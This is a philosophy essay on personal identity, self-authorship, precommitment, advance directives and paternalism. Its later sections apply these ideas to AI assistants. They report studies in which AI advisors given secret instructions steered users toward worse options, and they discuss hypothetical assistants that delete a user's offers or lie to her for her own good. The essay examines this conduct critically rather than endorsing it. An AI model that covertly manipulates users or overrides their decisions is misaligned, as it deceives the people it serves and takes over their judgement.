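This also helps with trauma, which Korsgaard raises in a footnote and then sets aside. She says that the surgeon's interference is clearly external because the patient's earlier character plays no part in the result. After a tragedy, it may play a large part. Imagine three people who survive the same car crash. One has a brain injury and loses his temper easily. Another lost a friend and gives up her job to campaign for safer roads. The third panics whenever she hears brakes. The campaigner's new life expresses a judgement about what the crash gave her reason to do. The third survivor's panic may owe something to her character too, since an anxious person might suffer more from it than a calm one, but that doesn't make the panic her own doing. So a change doesn't count as one's own just because one's character played some part in it.

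Upbringing is a harder case because there was no earlier adult who could have chosen it. Helen's parents praised her for telling the truth until she became truthful. If traits that come from outside cannot be her own, then neither her honesty nor anything she later chose because of it is her own. Korsgaard can answer that ownership depends on whether Helen later examines the trait and decides to keep it. A Kantian can add that Helen's parents did not overrule anyone when they gave her a character, whereas the surgeon replaced part of a character she already had.

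Social pressure can change a person slowly, without a surgeon and often without deception. Korsgaard quotes Mill's complaint about people who never ask what would suit their own character, because it doesn't occur to them to want anything except what is customary. Suppose Helen joins a law firm where everyone makes fun of poor clients. In her first month this upsets her, but after five years she does it too. Nobody forced her to, and she never decided to. She was strongly connected to herself from each day to the next, so by Parfit's measure nothing unusual happened. Korsgaard's view is most useful here, because it explains what is wrong with a change that was never large enough to notice. However, most people acquire much of their character this way. If authorial links were the only ones that mattered, many ordinary lives would contain very little of what matters. Korsgaard avoids this implication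 because she claims only that authorial links matter more.

### Endorsing a change afterwards

In another footnote, Korsgaard says that a desire that has simply arisen in someone can become more her own if she reflects on it and endorses it. She refers to Harry Frankfurt, who argued that people differ from other animals in caring about which desires move them. Helen can make her parents' honesty her own by endorsing it. Endorsement may even make a difference for the surgeon's patient. Helen wakes up brave and furious, but after a few months in court she decides that she would not go back to how she was before. Her courage then seems to belong to her in a way it did not on the first morning, though this does not excuse the surgeon.

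Helen used to think of caution as a virtue. Now suppose that the surgeon, besides making her brave, also changed her standards so that she despises caution. She is sincerely delighted with the result and has no second thoughts. But he produced her approval in the same way as he produced her courage, so her approval can hardly show that the courage is hers.

We could also require that Helen's standards be her own. If they become hers only when she endorses them, she needs further standards for endorsing them, and the surgeon could have altered those too. This regress might never end, in which case nobody could finish making anything her own. It might stop at a standard that the person has never endorsed. Or her standards might all support one another, but a skilled enough surgeon could install the whole set.

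The same problem arises without surgeons, because Helen's actual standards began in her parents' home. In her later work, Korsgaard suggests that the regress stops at principles without which nobody could act, but these are too general to settle whether Helen is right to consider caution a virtue. In *Self made*, Simon Cushing (2017) concludes that Robert Kane and Marya Schechtman, who both wanted the self to structure itself, have not described a self that does so. He doesn't regret this, because he thinks the worries that motivated them do not require a self that creates itself from nothing.

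The best line for a Kantian seems to be that a person can be the author of a change in herself if she judges it by standards she already has, wherever she got them. A novelist is the author of her book although she did not invent the language. A coward who asks for treatment judges the change by standards he already has, but a patient does not if the surgery that made her brave also gave her the standards by which she judges her courage. So approval after the change counts for something when it draws on standards that the change did not supply.

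One objection is that authorship then depends on history. Two women might be exactly alike today, yet only one would be the author of her courage. Parfit would find it strange that this should matter to either of them. People can also, apparently, take over a character gradually. If the surgeon's patient lives by her new standards for forty years, argues about them with her friends and revises some of them, it would be insulting to tell her that they are still the surgeon's. The same is true of someone who grew up in a strict religious community and stays in it after serious thought. Authorial connection therefore comes in degrees, just as connectedness does, so Korsgaard cannot use it to draw a sharp line between the changes that break a life and those that do not.

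### How people judge such changes

Psychologists have asked ordinary people when a changed person is still the same. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, told 148 Americans about Jim, who needs a partial brain transplant after a car accident. In different versions he wakes up unchanged, or has lost his ability to recognise objects, his memories, his desires or his moral conscience. Participants rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when he could not recognise objects, and 3.7 when he had lost his memories or his desires. It was 4.8 when he had lost his conscience, the only version in which people leaned towards saying he was not Jim.

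In a second experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently removed a single trait. They rated how much each pill would change the person who took it, from 0 percent (the same person) to 100 percent (a completely different person). Pills that removed moral traits averaged 61 percent, and those that removed other personality traits averaged 52. Pills that removed memories, desires or perceptual abilities all averaged around 40. A pill that removed cowardice averaged 53.5, so by their ratings Korsgaard's coward would change a good deal by taking it.

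Strohminger and Nichols also asked 79 people to imagine meeting a friend they had last seen forty years earlier, at twenty-five. The participants thought becoming cruel would alter the friend's true self by 71 percent and becoming honest by 61, but fading childhood memories by only 48.5. Simply counting links does not explain these results well. Losing all one's memories of commuting to work would remove many links, but it scored only 22 in the pill experiment. Other researchers replicated the study in 2025, according to FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in a register of replications.

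Improvements can also count as large changes, since participants gave a pill that removed criminality a score of 65. *Investigating the Moral Self* summarises later work by Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols, in which moral change in either direction disrupted people's judgements of identity more than memory loss or altered agency did. This finding need not count against Korsgaard, because having one's agency altered is different from having no say in a change.

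None of these experiments compared the same change when a person chose it and when someone else imposed it. Jim's injury was an accident, and people who take pills usually do so on purpose, but the two experiments used different traits and scales, so their scores cannot show whether choosing the change made a difference. An experiment could easily test this by telling half of the participants that a man asked his doctor for the cowardice pill, and the other half that his employer slipped it into his coffee.

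Phineas Gage was a responsible man who became impulsive and foul-tempered after an iron bar went through his skull in 1848, and his acquaintances said he was "no longer Gage". The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia’s “Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics”* reports Jennifer Rowe's suggestion that people might be more willing to call him the same man if he had consciously embraced the changes in his character.

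Such an experiment could refute Korsgaard's claim that stories about surgeons disturb us partly because the change comes from outside, but it could not show whether authorial links deserve more weight. It is also unclear what participants mean by their answers. The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom have objected that these studies confuse being the same person with being similar. Joshua Knobe points out in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* that in one sense the man after the accident is obviously Phineas. He compares the puzzle to concepts that people apply by two standards at once, as when they say that someone with a laboratory and a doctorate is not a true scientist. If he is right, the participants were mostly judging whether Jim still lived up to what they valued in him, and they could have answered that he did not while still expecting him to keep paying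 his mortgage.

### Persuasion by AI

People now discuss politics, money and their personal troubles with AI systems, which can change what they believe and want. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the political communication researcher Felix Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids this process by deceiving them. Korsgaard's view supports the distinction. If an assistant argues that Helen should pay into a pension and she agrees because the argument is good, the conviction is hers even though the idea came from outside. If the assistant gets the same result by hiding every alternative, it has acted more like the surgeon.

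Open argument by AI is very effective. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had helped to choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

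Another experiment gave participants a £1 bonus that they could donate to a children's charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a professional canvasser. The effects on opinion mostly wore off. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that its long, rapid messages may have left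 participants less opportunity to evaluate its claims and argue back. This complicates the idea that views people form through open argument are their own, because a reason that someone could inspect, but has no time to, does less to make the resulting belief hers.

People may also choose not to argue. Geoff Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which an AI wrote every message but the researchers told some participants they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more.

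Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared open and hidden persuasion. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions for eight weeks: an ordinary chatbot, an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation, or a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

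This is reassuring about elections, but the hidden chatbot may have done badly because it had to wait for the topic to arise and so had few chances, not because it was hidden. The size of the effect also doesn't determine whose view it is. A large change may be someone's own if she changed her mind after an hour of what she knew to be argument, whereas even a slight change isn't her own if a chatbot brought it about without her knowledge.

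Hidden steering works much better when people have come for advice on the decision being steered. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisors about decisions such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. Some of the advisors had secret instructions to promote a worse option, and they made the odds that a participant would prefer a worse option five to eight times higher. Most participants still called these advisors helpful. Among those who took financial advice, 87 percent said this of one kind of misaligned advisor and 79 percent of the other.

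### When users approve of what an assistant has changed

An assistant that aims to give Helen what she wants can succeed by meeting her preferences or by changing them into ones easier to meet. If its developers judge it by asking her afterwards whether she is satisfied, it will do equally well either way. The participants who liked their bad advisors show that this problem is practical as well as philosophical.

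The problem is more subtle in a trial with professional analysts, because the AI told no lies. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 analysts a data set and an AI agent, and asked each of them for a policy recommendation. Several of the decisions involved had two defensible answers. For each of these, the researchers flipped a coin to choose an answer, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts did not know about the coin. On the four analytical decisions, they went with the agent 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's points and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half said that the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

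They had some grounds for thinking the conclusions were their own. They heard reasons, could have rejected them, and reached conclusions that a competent analyst might defend. A junior colleague with strong opinions might have influenced them in a similar way. But if the coin had landed the other way, most of them would have chosen the other answer, and many would presumably have felt just as sure that it was theirs. Their later approval is therefore weak evidence that their own judgement settled the matter. The recommendation was theirs in roughly the sense that a speech written by someone else is a minister's once she has read, liked and delivered it. Helen might be content with that degree of ownership over her choice of mobile phone but not over her political convictions.

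Whether she would keep her view after learning how she came to hold it is a better test than whether she approves. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots persuade people less after disclosing that they intend to persuade, which suggests that some of their influence depends on people not thinking about that intent. The test is imperfect because people who have been warned may also dismiss good arguments.

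Corrections can have a similar effect. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The systems could shift belief substantially in both directions, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. But the effect reversed when the researchers later corrected the misleading claims. The AI had not changed these participants' standards of evidence, and they applied those standards once they had the facts.

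Helen can do the same if she finds out that her assistant has been steering her, as long as she can judge its influence by standards she had before she started using it. If she has talked to it every day since childhood, it will have helped form the standards she judges it by. She will then be like anyone looking back on their upbringing, except that a company may have had its own reasons for wanting her to turn out as she did.

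## When earlier commitments and present choices conflict

People sometimes foresee that their values will change and try to stop themselves from acting on the new ones. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade.

He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse if he ever wants to revoke it. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. He says the man who asks for her consent will be only "his corrupted later self". In middle age he does lose his ideals. He asks her to revoke the document and tells her that he releases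 her from her promise.

### Whom the wife promised

Most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from a promise they made to him, whatever the promise said. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. A smoker who has asked a friend to withhold cigarettes seems to be an exception, because the friend may keep refusing when he begs for one. Parfit's explanation is that addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, whereas the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly.

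So if his wife shares the usual view and still thinks he cannot release her, she must believe that in some sense he is not the man she made the promise to. Parfit thinks she can plausibly believe this. She loves the young man she married, and in her view he has gone. It is as if she had promised someone who has since died that she would help his children, and nobody is left to release her. Parfit does not claim that a new self begins at any definite point, and he says that the example is partly about the wife's own beliefs and emotions. Nor can people escape their obligations by claiming to be a new self whenever it suits them. For example, a man who robbed a bank this morning could not convincingly blame an earlier self.

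Parfit thinks that obligations weaken by degrees as connectedness does. He says the same about punishment, and suggests that a Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses at ninety to injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty may no longer deserve any. The example of the wife's promise fits awkwardly with this view because she has to consent or refuse. If her husband is still partly the young man, it isn't clear what a partial release would allow her to do. She has grown older too, and Parfit thinks that weaker connectedness may also reduce the obligation of the person who made a promise. He introduces the example by supposing that the person who received the promise has changed much more. If the wife has in fact changed as much as her husband, she may have little obligation to keep her promise, even though nobody can release her from it.

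The example also conflicts with Parfit's defence of future selves, who he said have no vote. The young Russian gives away a fortune that an older man will want, and makes sure the older man cannot stop him. If the smoking boy may not ruin a future self's health, Parfit needs to explain why the Russian may give away a future self's fortune. He can answer that losing an estate is less serious than dying of lung cancer, and that the peasants benefit. These are good answers, but the wife could weigh them without deciding whether her husband has become a different self.

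### At war with himself

Korsgaard discusses the Russian in the ninth chapter of *Self-Constitution*, where she distinguishes private reasons from public ones. She compares private reasons to toothbrushes, which are much alike although everyone needs their own. Suppose you and I want the same object, and each of us has a private reason to get it. I can admit that you have as good a reason to shoot me as I have to shoot you, but your reason has no force for me, so I conclude only that I had better shoot first. If our reasons are public, they have force for both of us, so I have to take yours into account when I decide what to do.

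Korsgaard argues that people must also treat their reasons as public within their own lives. If Helen's reasons on Sunday had no force for her on Friday, nothing would unite her as one agent across the two days. The Russian does not treat his reasons this way. According to Korsgaard, he expects his values to change, not to become irrational. In a passage Garnett quotes, she says that he regards his future reasons as "tools and obstacles", and mainly as obstacles. His younger self is trying to ensure that his older self loses. She concludes that he is at war with himself and fails as an agent.

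The young Russian expects his wife to hold him to the plan by holding herself to it. Korsgaard asks why he can't do the same if she can. Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, takes the question to be rhetorical unless something like mental illness will impair his agency. On this reading, his mistake is to merely predict his later opinions, as he might predict a stranger's, instead of asking whether they will be justified. If middle-aged landowners understand something about farming that students miss, he should reconsider the gift now, but if they are just greedy, he should resolve now not to become like them.

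But Korsgaard's question has an answer. The Russian expects to gradually acquire beliefs that make keeping the land seem right, rather than to give in to a temptation he still recognises as one. A resolution will not be much use to him once he sincerely thinks it was a mistake. His wife may change as well, since she will live in the same house and share the same money, but the arrangement fails only if both of them change.

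Garnett objects that even a supremely virtuous person might learn, on good evidence, that she will one day stop responding to some important moral reasons. She may then have a duty to limit the damage. For example, a judge who knows that a brain disease will make her cruel could arrange for her colleagues to remove her when it does. She is plotting against her future self, but this hardly shows she has failed to unify herself now.

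Korsgaard can reply that the judge, unlike the Russian, regards the change as a decline. Garnett answers that private reasons are enough for the Russian to see it that way too. Suppose he believes that every nobleman ought to give his land to his own serfs. This belief gives nobody else a reason to help his serfs, but it applies to him at fifty as much as at twenty-five, so he can judge the older landowner by the same standard as his younger self.

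Parfit's Russian may be closer to the judge than Korsgaard allows. He calls his later self corrupted, an odd word for someone whose values are merely different. If he means it, he has already done what Korsgaard asks by considering the landowner's opinions and judging them wrong, and the document protects that judgement. Her criticism then applies only to someone who signs the same document without caring whether his later self will be right.

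### What Bratman's account would say

The young Russian arranges for the land to go to the peasants whatever he intends at fifty, so unlike Bratman when he plans a flight, he doesn't rely on his later intention. Bratman could therefore agree with Korsgaard that the young Russian isn't acting together with his later self. But he need not say that the young Russian fails as an agent, since people often make plans that will work without their later cooperation.

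Bratman also has a test for when a person should stick to a plan, which Hinchman (2010) sets out and criticises in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*. She should expect to regret abandoning the plan but not to regret carrying it out. Helen's resolution to skip a party before an exam meets both conditions, while the plan to drink the toxin in Gregory Kavka's puzzle meets neither. In the puzzle, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink, at noon the next day, a toxin that will make you quite ill for a day or two. He pays in the morning, whether or not you go on to drink it. By noon you would regret drinking the toxin and would not regret leaving it alone, so it seems that you cannot really form the intention.

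The Russian fails the test too, because he expects to regret the gift at fifty and to be glad if he has kept the land. But his plan is very different from the plan to drink the toxin, because he thinks he has an excellent reason to give the land away, while nobody has any reason to drink the toxin. The test gives the same result in both cases because it counts a regret the same way whether or not the person thinks the values behind it are sound.

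Hinchman argues that passing the test is not enough either. If you had an important lecture to prepare, reconsidering the toxin in the morning might distract you so badly that being ill would be better. You would then regret reconsidering and would not regret drinking the toxin. But you still couldn't intend to drink it, because none of this gives you a reason to drink it. Hinchman suggests that an intention has authority only if the person can later act on it out of reasonable trust in herself as she was when she formed it. The Russian lacks such trust in both directions, since as a student he doesn't trust the landowner he will become to respect the plan, and as a landowner he doesn't trust the judgement of the student who made it.

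Bratman would let the landowner reconsider, since the landowner believes he now has better reasons. This does not settle what his wife should do, because she made a promise rather than a plan. And if the peasants heard about the gift years ago and turned down work elsewhere because they were counting on it, they have a claim that he cannot cancel by changing his mind.

### Which man to obey

If Korsgaard is right that the young socialist and the landowner are one agent, his wife has two conflicting instructions from the same agent and needs a rule for deciding which prevails. One rule is that the latest decision counts, as with the general's orders or with wills. Another is that an agent can put some decisions beyond its own reach. For example, no later German parliament may amend away the constitution's guarantee of human dignity. Both rules assume that a single agent made both decisions,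 so she cannot choose between the rules on the ground that he is one agent. If a person is like a state, as Korsgaard suggests, the young socialist and the landowner each claim to be its "legislative voice".

Perhaps the Russian's wife should look at what the younger and older man each want. Lenman (2009), in *The Politics of the Self*, treats the Russian as an example of political conflict within one life. Ideally, Lenman thinks, a person's choices at any time would be acceptable to her from the outlook she has then and from those she has at all other times. He does not think this ideal overrides everything else. He imagines Derek, who falls for a neo-Nazi ideology as a teenager and later becomes a decent liberal. Young Derek would despise the man he becomes, but Lenman says the mature Derek need not care much, because he can dismiss the teenager's outlook as unreasonable.

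Suppose that Derek at eighteen had signed his inheritance over to a fascist party and made his girlfriend promise to ignore any later change of heart. Hardly anyone would want her to keep the promise. Yet the arrangement is exactly like the Russian's, so people who sympathise with the young Russian are probably responding to his ideals and not to the fact that he came first. Lenman accepts that mature Derek can judge his youth only by the values he has now, but the landowner can dismiss the student's socialism in the same way. Lenman describes such differences as irreconcilable. To choose between the two men, the wife would have to use her own values, and then she would not be obeying either of them.

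The husband is competent and is the person his wife made the promise to, so it seems right that he can release her from her promise to refuse consent. But that release does not oblige her to consent. The document gave her a veto, which she may use because the peasants need the land or have relied on getting it. She can refuse without treating her husband as dead, and can still admit that he may have learned something since he was a student.

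### Margo's directive

The landowner can argue with his wife, but someone with severe dementia may be unable to confirm or replace an earlier decision. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, an Alzheimer's patient whom a medical student had visited and written about. She seemed to enjoy reading mysteries, although her place in the book changed unpredictably from day to day, and she painted the same picture at every art class. She loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and the student thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagines that years earlier, when she was fully competent, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed after getting Alzheimer's. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

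Dworkin thinks giving Margo the antibiotics would violate her autonomy. In his view, autonomy matters mainly because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Margo can no longer do this, so nothing she says now can cancel what she decided when she could. Dworkin calls the continuing authority of her earlier decision precedent autonomy. The decision would have little authority if we let people decide for themselves only because they usually know what is good for them, since Margo had never lived with dementia when she made it.

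Dworkin also denies that treatment would be in Margo's best interests overall. She has an experiential interest in her sandwiches and paintings because she enjoys them. She also has critical interests, which concern what makes her life good by her own standards, such as not ending it in complete dependence. A person can still have critical interests after forgetting them. Dworkin allows that there might be other reasons for treating Margo as she now wishes, but thinks doing so would still override her autonomy.

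Rebecca Dresser, who works on law and medical ethics, defends the present patient in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubts that most people care as much as Dworkin supposes about giving their lives a coherent shape, since many deal with events as they arise. People who sign directives often know little about dementia, and they cannot revise their directives once they have it. She thinks the state may reasonably protect a patient who is plainly enjoying life from a directive that would let her die. In earlier work, Dresser also used Parfit's view to argue that if little connects the patient to the woman who signed, it is hard to see why that woman should decide what happens to the patient.

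This last argument uses the idea of successive selves to support the later self, whereas Parfit's example of the Russian landowner uses it to support the earlier one. The two arguments do not contradict each other, because the wife asks who can release her from a promise and Margo's doctor asks whom the directive will harm. But accepting Reductionism does not by itself settle which stage of a life to favour. Dworkin's view also treats the two cases differently. It favours the earlier Margo but would let the landowner change his mind, because he is competent to make a new decision.

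### Valuing without planning

Agnieszka Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), argues that Dworkin and Dresser both overlook what many patients can still do. She agrees with Dworkin that autonomy matters but thinks he sets too demanding a standard for it. A patient who cannot plan a week or remember how her life has gone may still value things. Valuing is more than wanting. Someone who wants a sandwich will not mind if the craving passes, but someone who values her friendships thinks it would be a mistake or a loss to stop caring about them. What people value also affects how they regard themselves, and neither valuing nor this self-regard requires a view of one's life as a whole.

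One of Jaworska's examples is Dr. B, an Alzheimer's patient who took part in a psychologist's research. He considered the research serious work and dismissed the games at his day-care centre as filler. He could not have designed a study or organised his week around one, but he had a view about what was worth his time. Jaworska holds that patients like him can still supply the principles of their own lives, and that their carers can help by working out how to put these into practice.

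Korsgaard's account fits Jaworska's position better than Dworkin's whenever a patient still values things. Dworkin's position has initial appeal if persons are agents, because Margo's decision could stand after she loses the ability to make a new one, just as a state's laws remain in force when its parliament can no longer meet. But Dr. B still has a practical identity that gives him reasons. He needs help working out how to act on his values, as people do when they hire an accountant. If he has come to value the life he has now, an old directive should not overrule him just because he couldn't have planned that life.

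Margo's case is harder because the student's description does not show whether she values anything or only enjoys herself. If she only enjoys herself, then on an account of persons as agents, her earlier decision is the last one anyone can attribute to her. But it does not follow that her doctor must obey it. On Korsgaard's view people have obligations even to animals, and a contented woman with a curable infection surely has at least as strong a claim to treatment as a contented dog. So the earlier Margo may keep authority over her property and funeral without having authority to require others to let a happy patient die.

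Emily Walsh's conclusion in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* (2020) is closer to Dresser's. She compares dementia to experiences that change people in ways they could not have imagined. A healthy person doesn't know what life with dementia will be like for her, and her preferences may change along with her mind. Walsh argues that when a patient's present preferences conflict with her directive, the present ones should prevail. But if ignorance alone were the problem, hardly any major decision would have authority, since people become parents without knowing what it will be like. A parent, however, can go on making decisions afterwards, using what she has learned.

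Dutch courts have decided a case of this kind. In 2016, a doctor ended the life of a seventy-four-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's. She had asked for euthanasia in writing, but had said that she wanted it when she herself thought the time was right. In the nursing home, she gave conflicting answers about whether she wanted to die. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and her family held her down when she stirred during the procedure. A court acquitted the doctor in 2019. In 2020, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that doctors may act on a written request from a patient who can no longer confirm it, provided that the law's other conditions are met. One of these is unbearable suffering, a condition Margo would not meet.

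The Dutch woman's directive seems to have left the final decision to her later self. If so, her doctor could respect her earlier choice only by waiting for a decision she might never have been able to make.

### Values a person does not hold yet

The young Russian and the healthy Margo try to make a later self live by present values. A paternalist might do the reverse and override what someone wants now for the sake of values she will hold later. This could arise in an example from the philosopher Paul Bou-Habib, in which someone cares so much about being young that she accepts a miserable old age in exchange for small gains in her youth. Suppose Helen skips her pension for this reason. At seventy, she may still think it was worth it, or she may have come to reject the outlook that led her to do it. Rejecting that outlook is more than regret, since a gambler can regret losing a bet that he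 still thinks was sensible.

If Helen's outlook is going to change, three common objections to paternalism become less convincing.

- *Others do not know what is good for her.* Helen knows her present values better than anyone else does, but she has no such insight into what she will value at seventy. Someone who has watched many people grow old may predict it better.
- *It is good for people to run their own lives.* If her youthful outlook governs everything, she will have little control over her life at seventy, when she will be too poor to live as she then thinks best.
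- *It is disrespectful to overrule a competent adult.* The paternalist need not call Helen foolish or incompetent. Her judgement at twenty conflicts with her judgement at seventy, and the paternalist is trying to give weight to both.

This argument doesn't depend on Reductionism. Someone who believes in souls could accept it and say that Helen has the same soul throughout her life but changes her mind about how to live. Wilkinson could protect only patients whose earlier and later selves had lost much of their connection, but Helen may keep most of her memories and habits and still reverse her view of youth and age.

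Others could also wait to help Helen until she is old, leaving her free to choose in the meantime. The paternalist can reply that rescue often costs much more than prevention, and that people may choose the cheaper of two permissible ways to help. This is a sensible reason for compulsory pensions, but it is a reason to protect taxpayers rather than Helen.

Nobody can be sure that Helen will change. Suppose four in five people with her outlook give it up by seventy. The others will keep it all their lives, and compulsory saving will make them worse off by their own standards at every age. The paternalist can reply that respecting Helen includes taking account of how she may change, and that we also stop people from imposing serious risks on others even when no harm would have resulted. Few people would apply this reasoning to every risk. Jane may one day despise the tattoo she wants, but she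 will probably still be able to live as she likes, or pay someone to remove it. So it seems reasonable to require, before interfering, both a serious chance that the person will reject her present values and a serious chance that she will end up badly off.

The Russian's case is a harder test. If his later values count, officials would seem to have a reason to stop the young socialist from giving away his land, because he will want it when he is a conservative. The paternalist can answer that the Russian needs only enough to live on, so officials could at most make him keep a small farm. This limit is plausible, but it depends much more on how bad poverty is than on his later beliefs.

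Some changes of values would make a person suffer severely later in life even if she were never poor. Suppose Helen is likely to join a strict religious community at forty and will then be tormented by having lived with a boyfriend at twenty. It would be absurd to stop her from moving in with him to prevent that torment. To explain why, the paternalist would probably have to say that the community's values are mistaken, or that its members put them into her head. But then he is no longer just balancing Helen's two outlooks, and people who disagree with him about religion can make the familiar complaint that he is imposing his own values.

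A Kantian can agree that Helen should take her later values into account. If reasons are public in Korsgaard's sense, Helen cannot dismiss what she will care about at seventy merely because she does not care about it yet. But she has to judge whether those values will be sound, as the Russian should have judged the landowner's. A paternalist who judges this for her takes over a decision she is able to make. The paternalist's best reply is that if Helen spends her savings at twenty, she cannot get them back at seventy, when her judgement may be better. Pensions are also an unusually easy case for the paternalist, because very few of the outlooks Helen might have by then would make her glad to be poor.

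## Whose authority an AI assistant should respect

A government that wants Helen to save for her old age has to pass a law, which she can read and vote against. An AI assistant that handles her money and messages could get the same result without telling her, by moving a payment or leaving an option out of a summary. Korsgaard's reply to Parfit is about persons, not software, but someone who objects to such interference might hope to rule it out with an argument based on her account, which would run roughly as follows.

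1. If Reductionism is true, a choice that harms a weakly connected future self is morally like a choice that harms somebody else.
2. An assistant may refuse to help its user harm somebody else, so it may also act for her future self against her present choice.
3. But a person is one agent over her whole life, because she has to deliberate and act as one.
4. So her future self is not like somebody else, and the assistant has no such licence.
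5. Therefore the assistant should do what the user tells it now.

Even if everything before it is true, the last step does not follow.

### What unity leaves out

Most paternalists, unlike Parfit, have never doubted that the person they overrule is the person they protect. A doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare her patient already believes he is one person, so proof that he is a single agent from youth to old age won't make her stop. Unity removes one argument for interfering but leaves the older ones unanswered. To reach the fifth step, we also need a premise about respect that no account of identity contains, namely that people wrong a competent adult when they overrule her for her own good.

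The argument also changes its subject. The third step is about the extended agent, who makes plans and carries them out over decades, but the fifth is about whatever Helen types tonight. Korsgaard denied that a merely present self has reasons of its own, so tonight's message can't have authority just because it is the latest. An assistant with three years of Helen's messages may have a fuller record of her plans than she can remember. Its designers could say that it acts for the extended agent against a passing mood, without appealing to future selves.

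One reply to them needs no theory of persons. An assistant that answers Helen's letters does so in her name and only because she asked it to, so if she withdraws the instruction, it has no authority to continue. People treat estate agents and secretaries the same way. Doctors and states are different, because a doctor has duties that her patients did not give her and a state has powers of its own. The reply explains why an assistant may not go on acting for Helen after she tells it to stop, but not why it should help with whatever she wants instead, or what would be wrong with arranging her information so that she never changes her mind.

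### Taking over someone's judgement

The account of respect in Cholbi's *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2016) could supply the missing premise. Cholbi thinks paternalism treats a person's judgement as inferior, and that how wrong it is depends partly on which of three powers the paternalist interferes with. Recognition is the power to see an option as worth considering. Discrimination is the power to choose between such options, and satisfaction is the power to carry out the choice.

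Suppose an assistant sorts a novelist's email and has some evidence in its records that she takes on too much work. It could delete offers before she sees them, which would interfere with recognition. It could exaggerate how long a commission would take, which would interfere with discrimination. Or, on a day she has already decided to spend writing, it could tell her falsely that a friend had cancelled lunch, which would interfere only with satisfaction. On Cholbi's ranking, deleting the offers is the hardest to justify, because whoever controls a person's options also controls what is left for her to choose and carry out. The lie about lunch at least serves an end she chose herself. Cholbi adds that a paternalist who must interfere should interfere with the least basic power that will achieve the paternalist's purpose.

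Cholbi counts withholding information as paternalism, even though it doesn't interrupt the other person's reasoning. This matters for assistants because much of their work is sorting and summarising. He regards giving reasons as generally respectful, because it lets the other person show that she can respond to them. But he accepts George Tsai's point that someone can give reasons disrespectfully, for instance by overwhelming a person with them while rushing her to decide. AI systems that persuade people through the length and speed of their messages may do this even when every sentence is true.

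People often reason badly, and a paternalist may have good evidence of this. Cholbi replies that to respect people is to honour a boundary between agents, not to estimate their competence. Kant described this as not encroaching on what belongs to another. To respect a person's ends is to suppose that they rest on adequate reasons, although she will sometimes be wrong. But this can't mean ignoring plain mistakes. If Helen has misplaced a decimal point, nobody can sincerely suppose that her reasons are adequate. The assistant should show her the error and let her decide what to do about it.

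Cholbi's account, which quotes Korsgaard's description of deliberation, also helps us understand the extended agent, though he does not apply it this way. The powers he describes belong to someone who lasts for decades, but that person can use them only when deciding. The only way to consult the Helen who has a whole life to lead is to ask the Helen who is there today. Her instruction therefore has authority when it expresses a decision rather than a craving that bypasses her judgement.

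Her earlier plan was also a decision, but a later decision can take an earlier one into account, whereas someone making a plan can only guess what she will think later. Similarly, a second doctor's opinion carries extra weight if that doctor has read the first one's notes. So when both decisions are real ones, the later has the better claim to be respected. That claim is weaker if she made the later decision without knowing about the earlier one, which matters for assistants with long memories.

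### The objection from future selves

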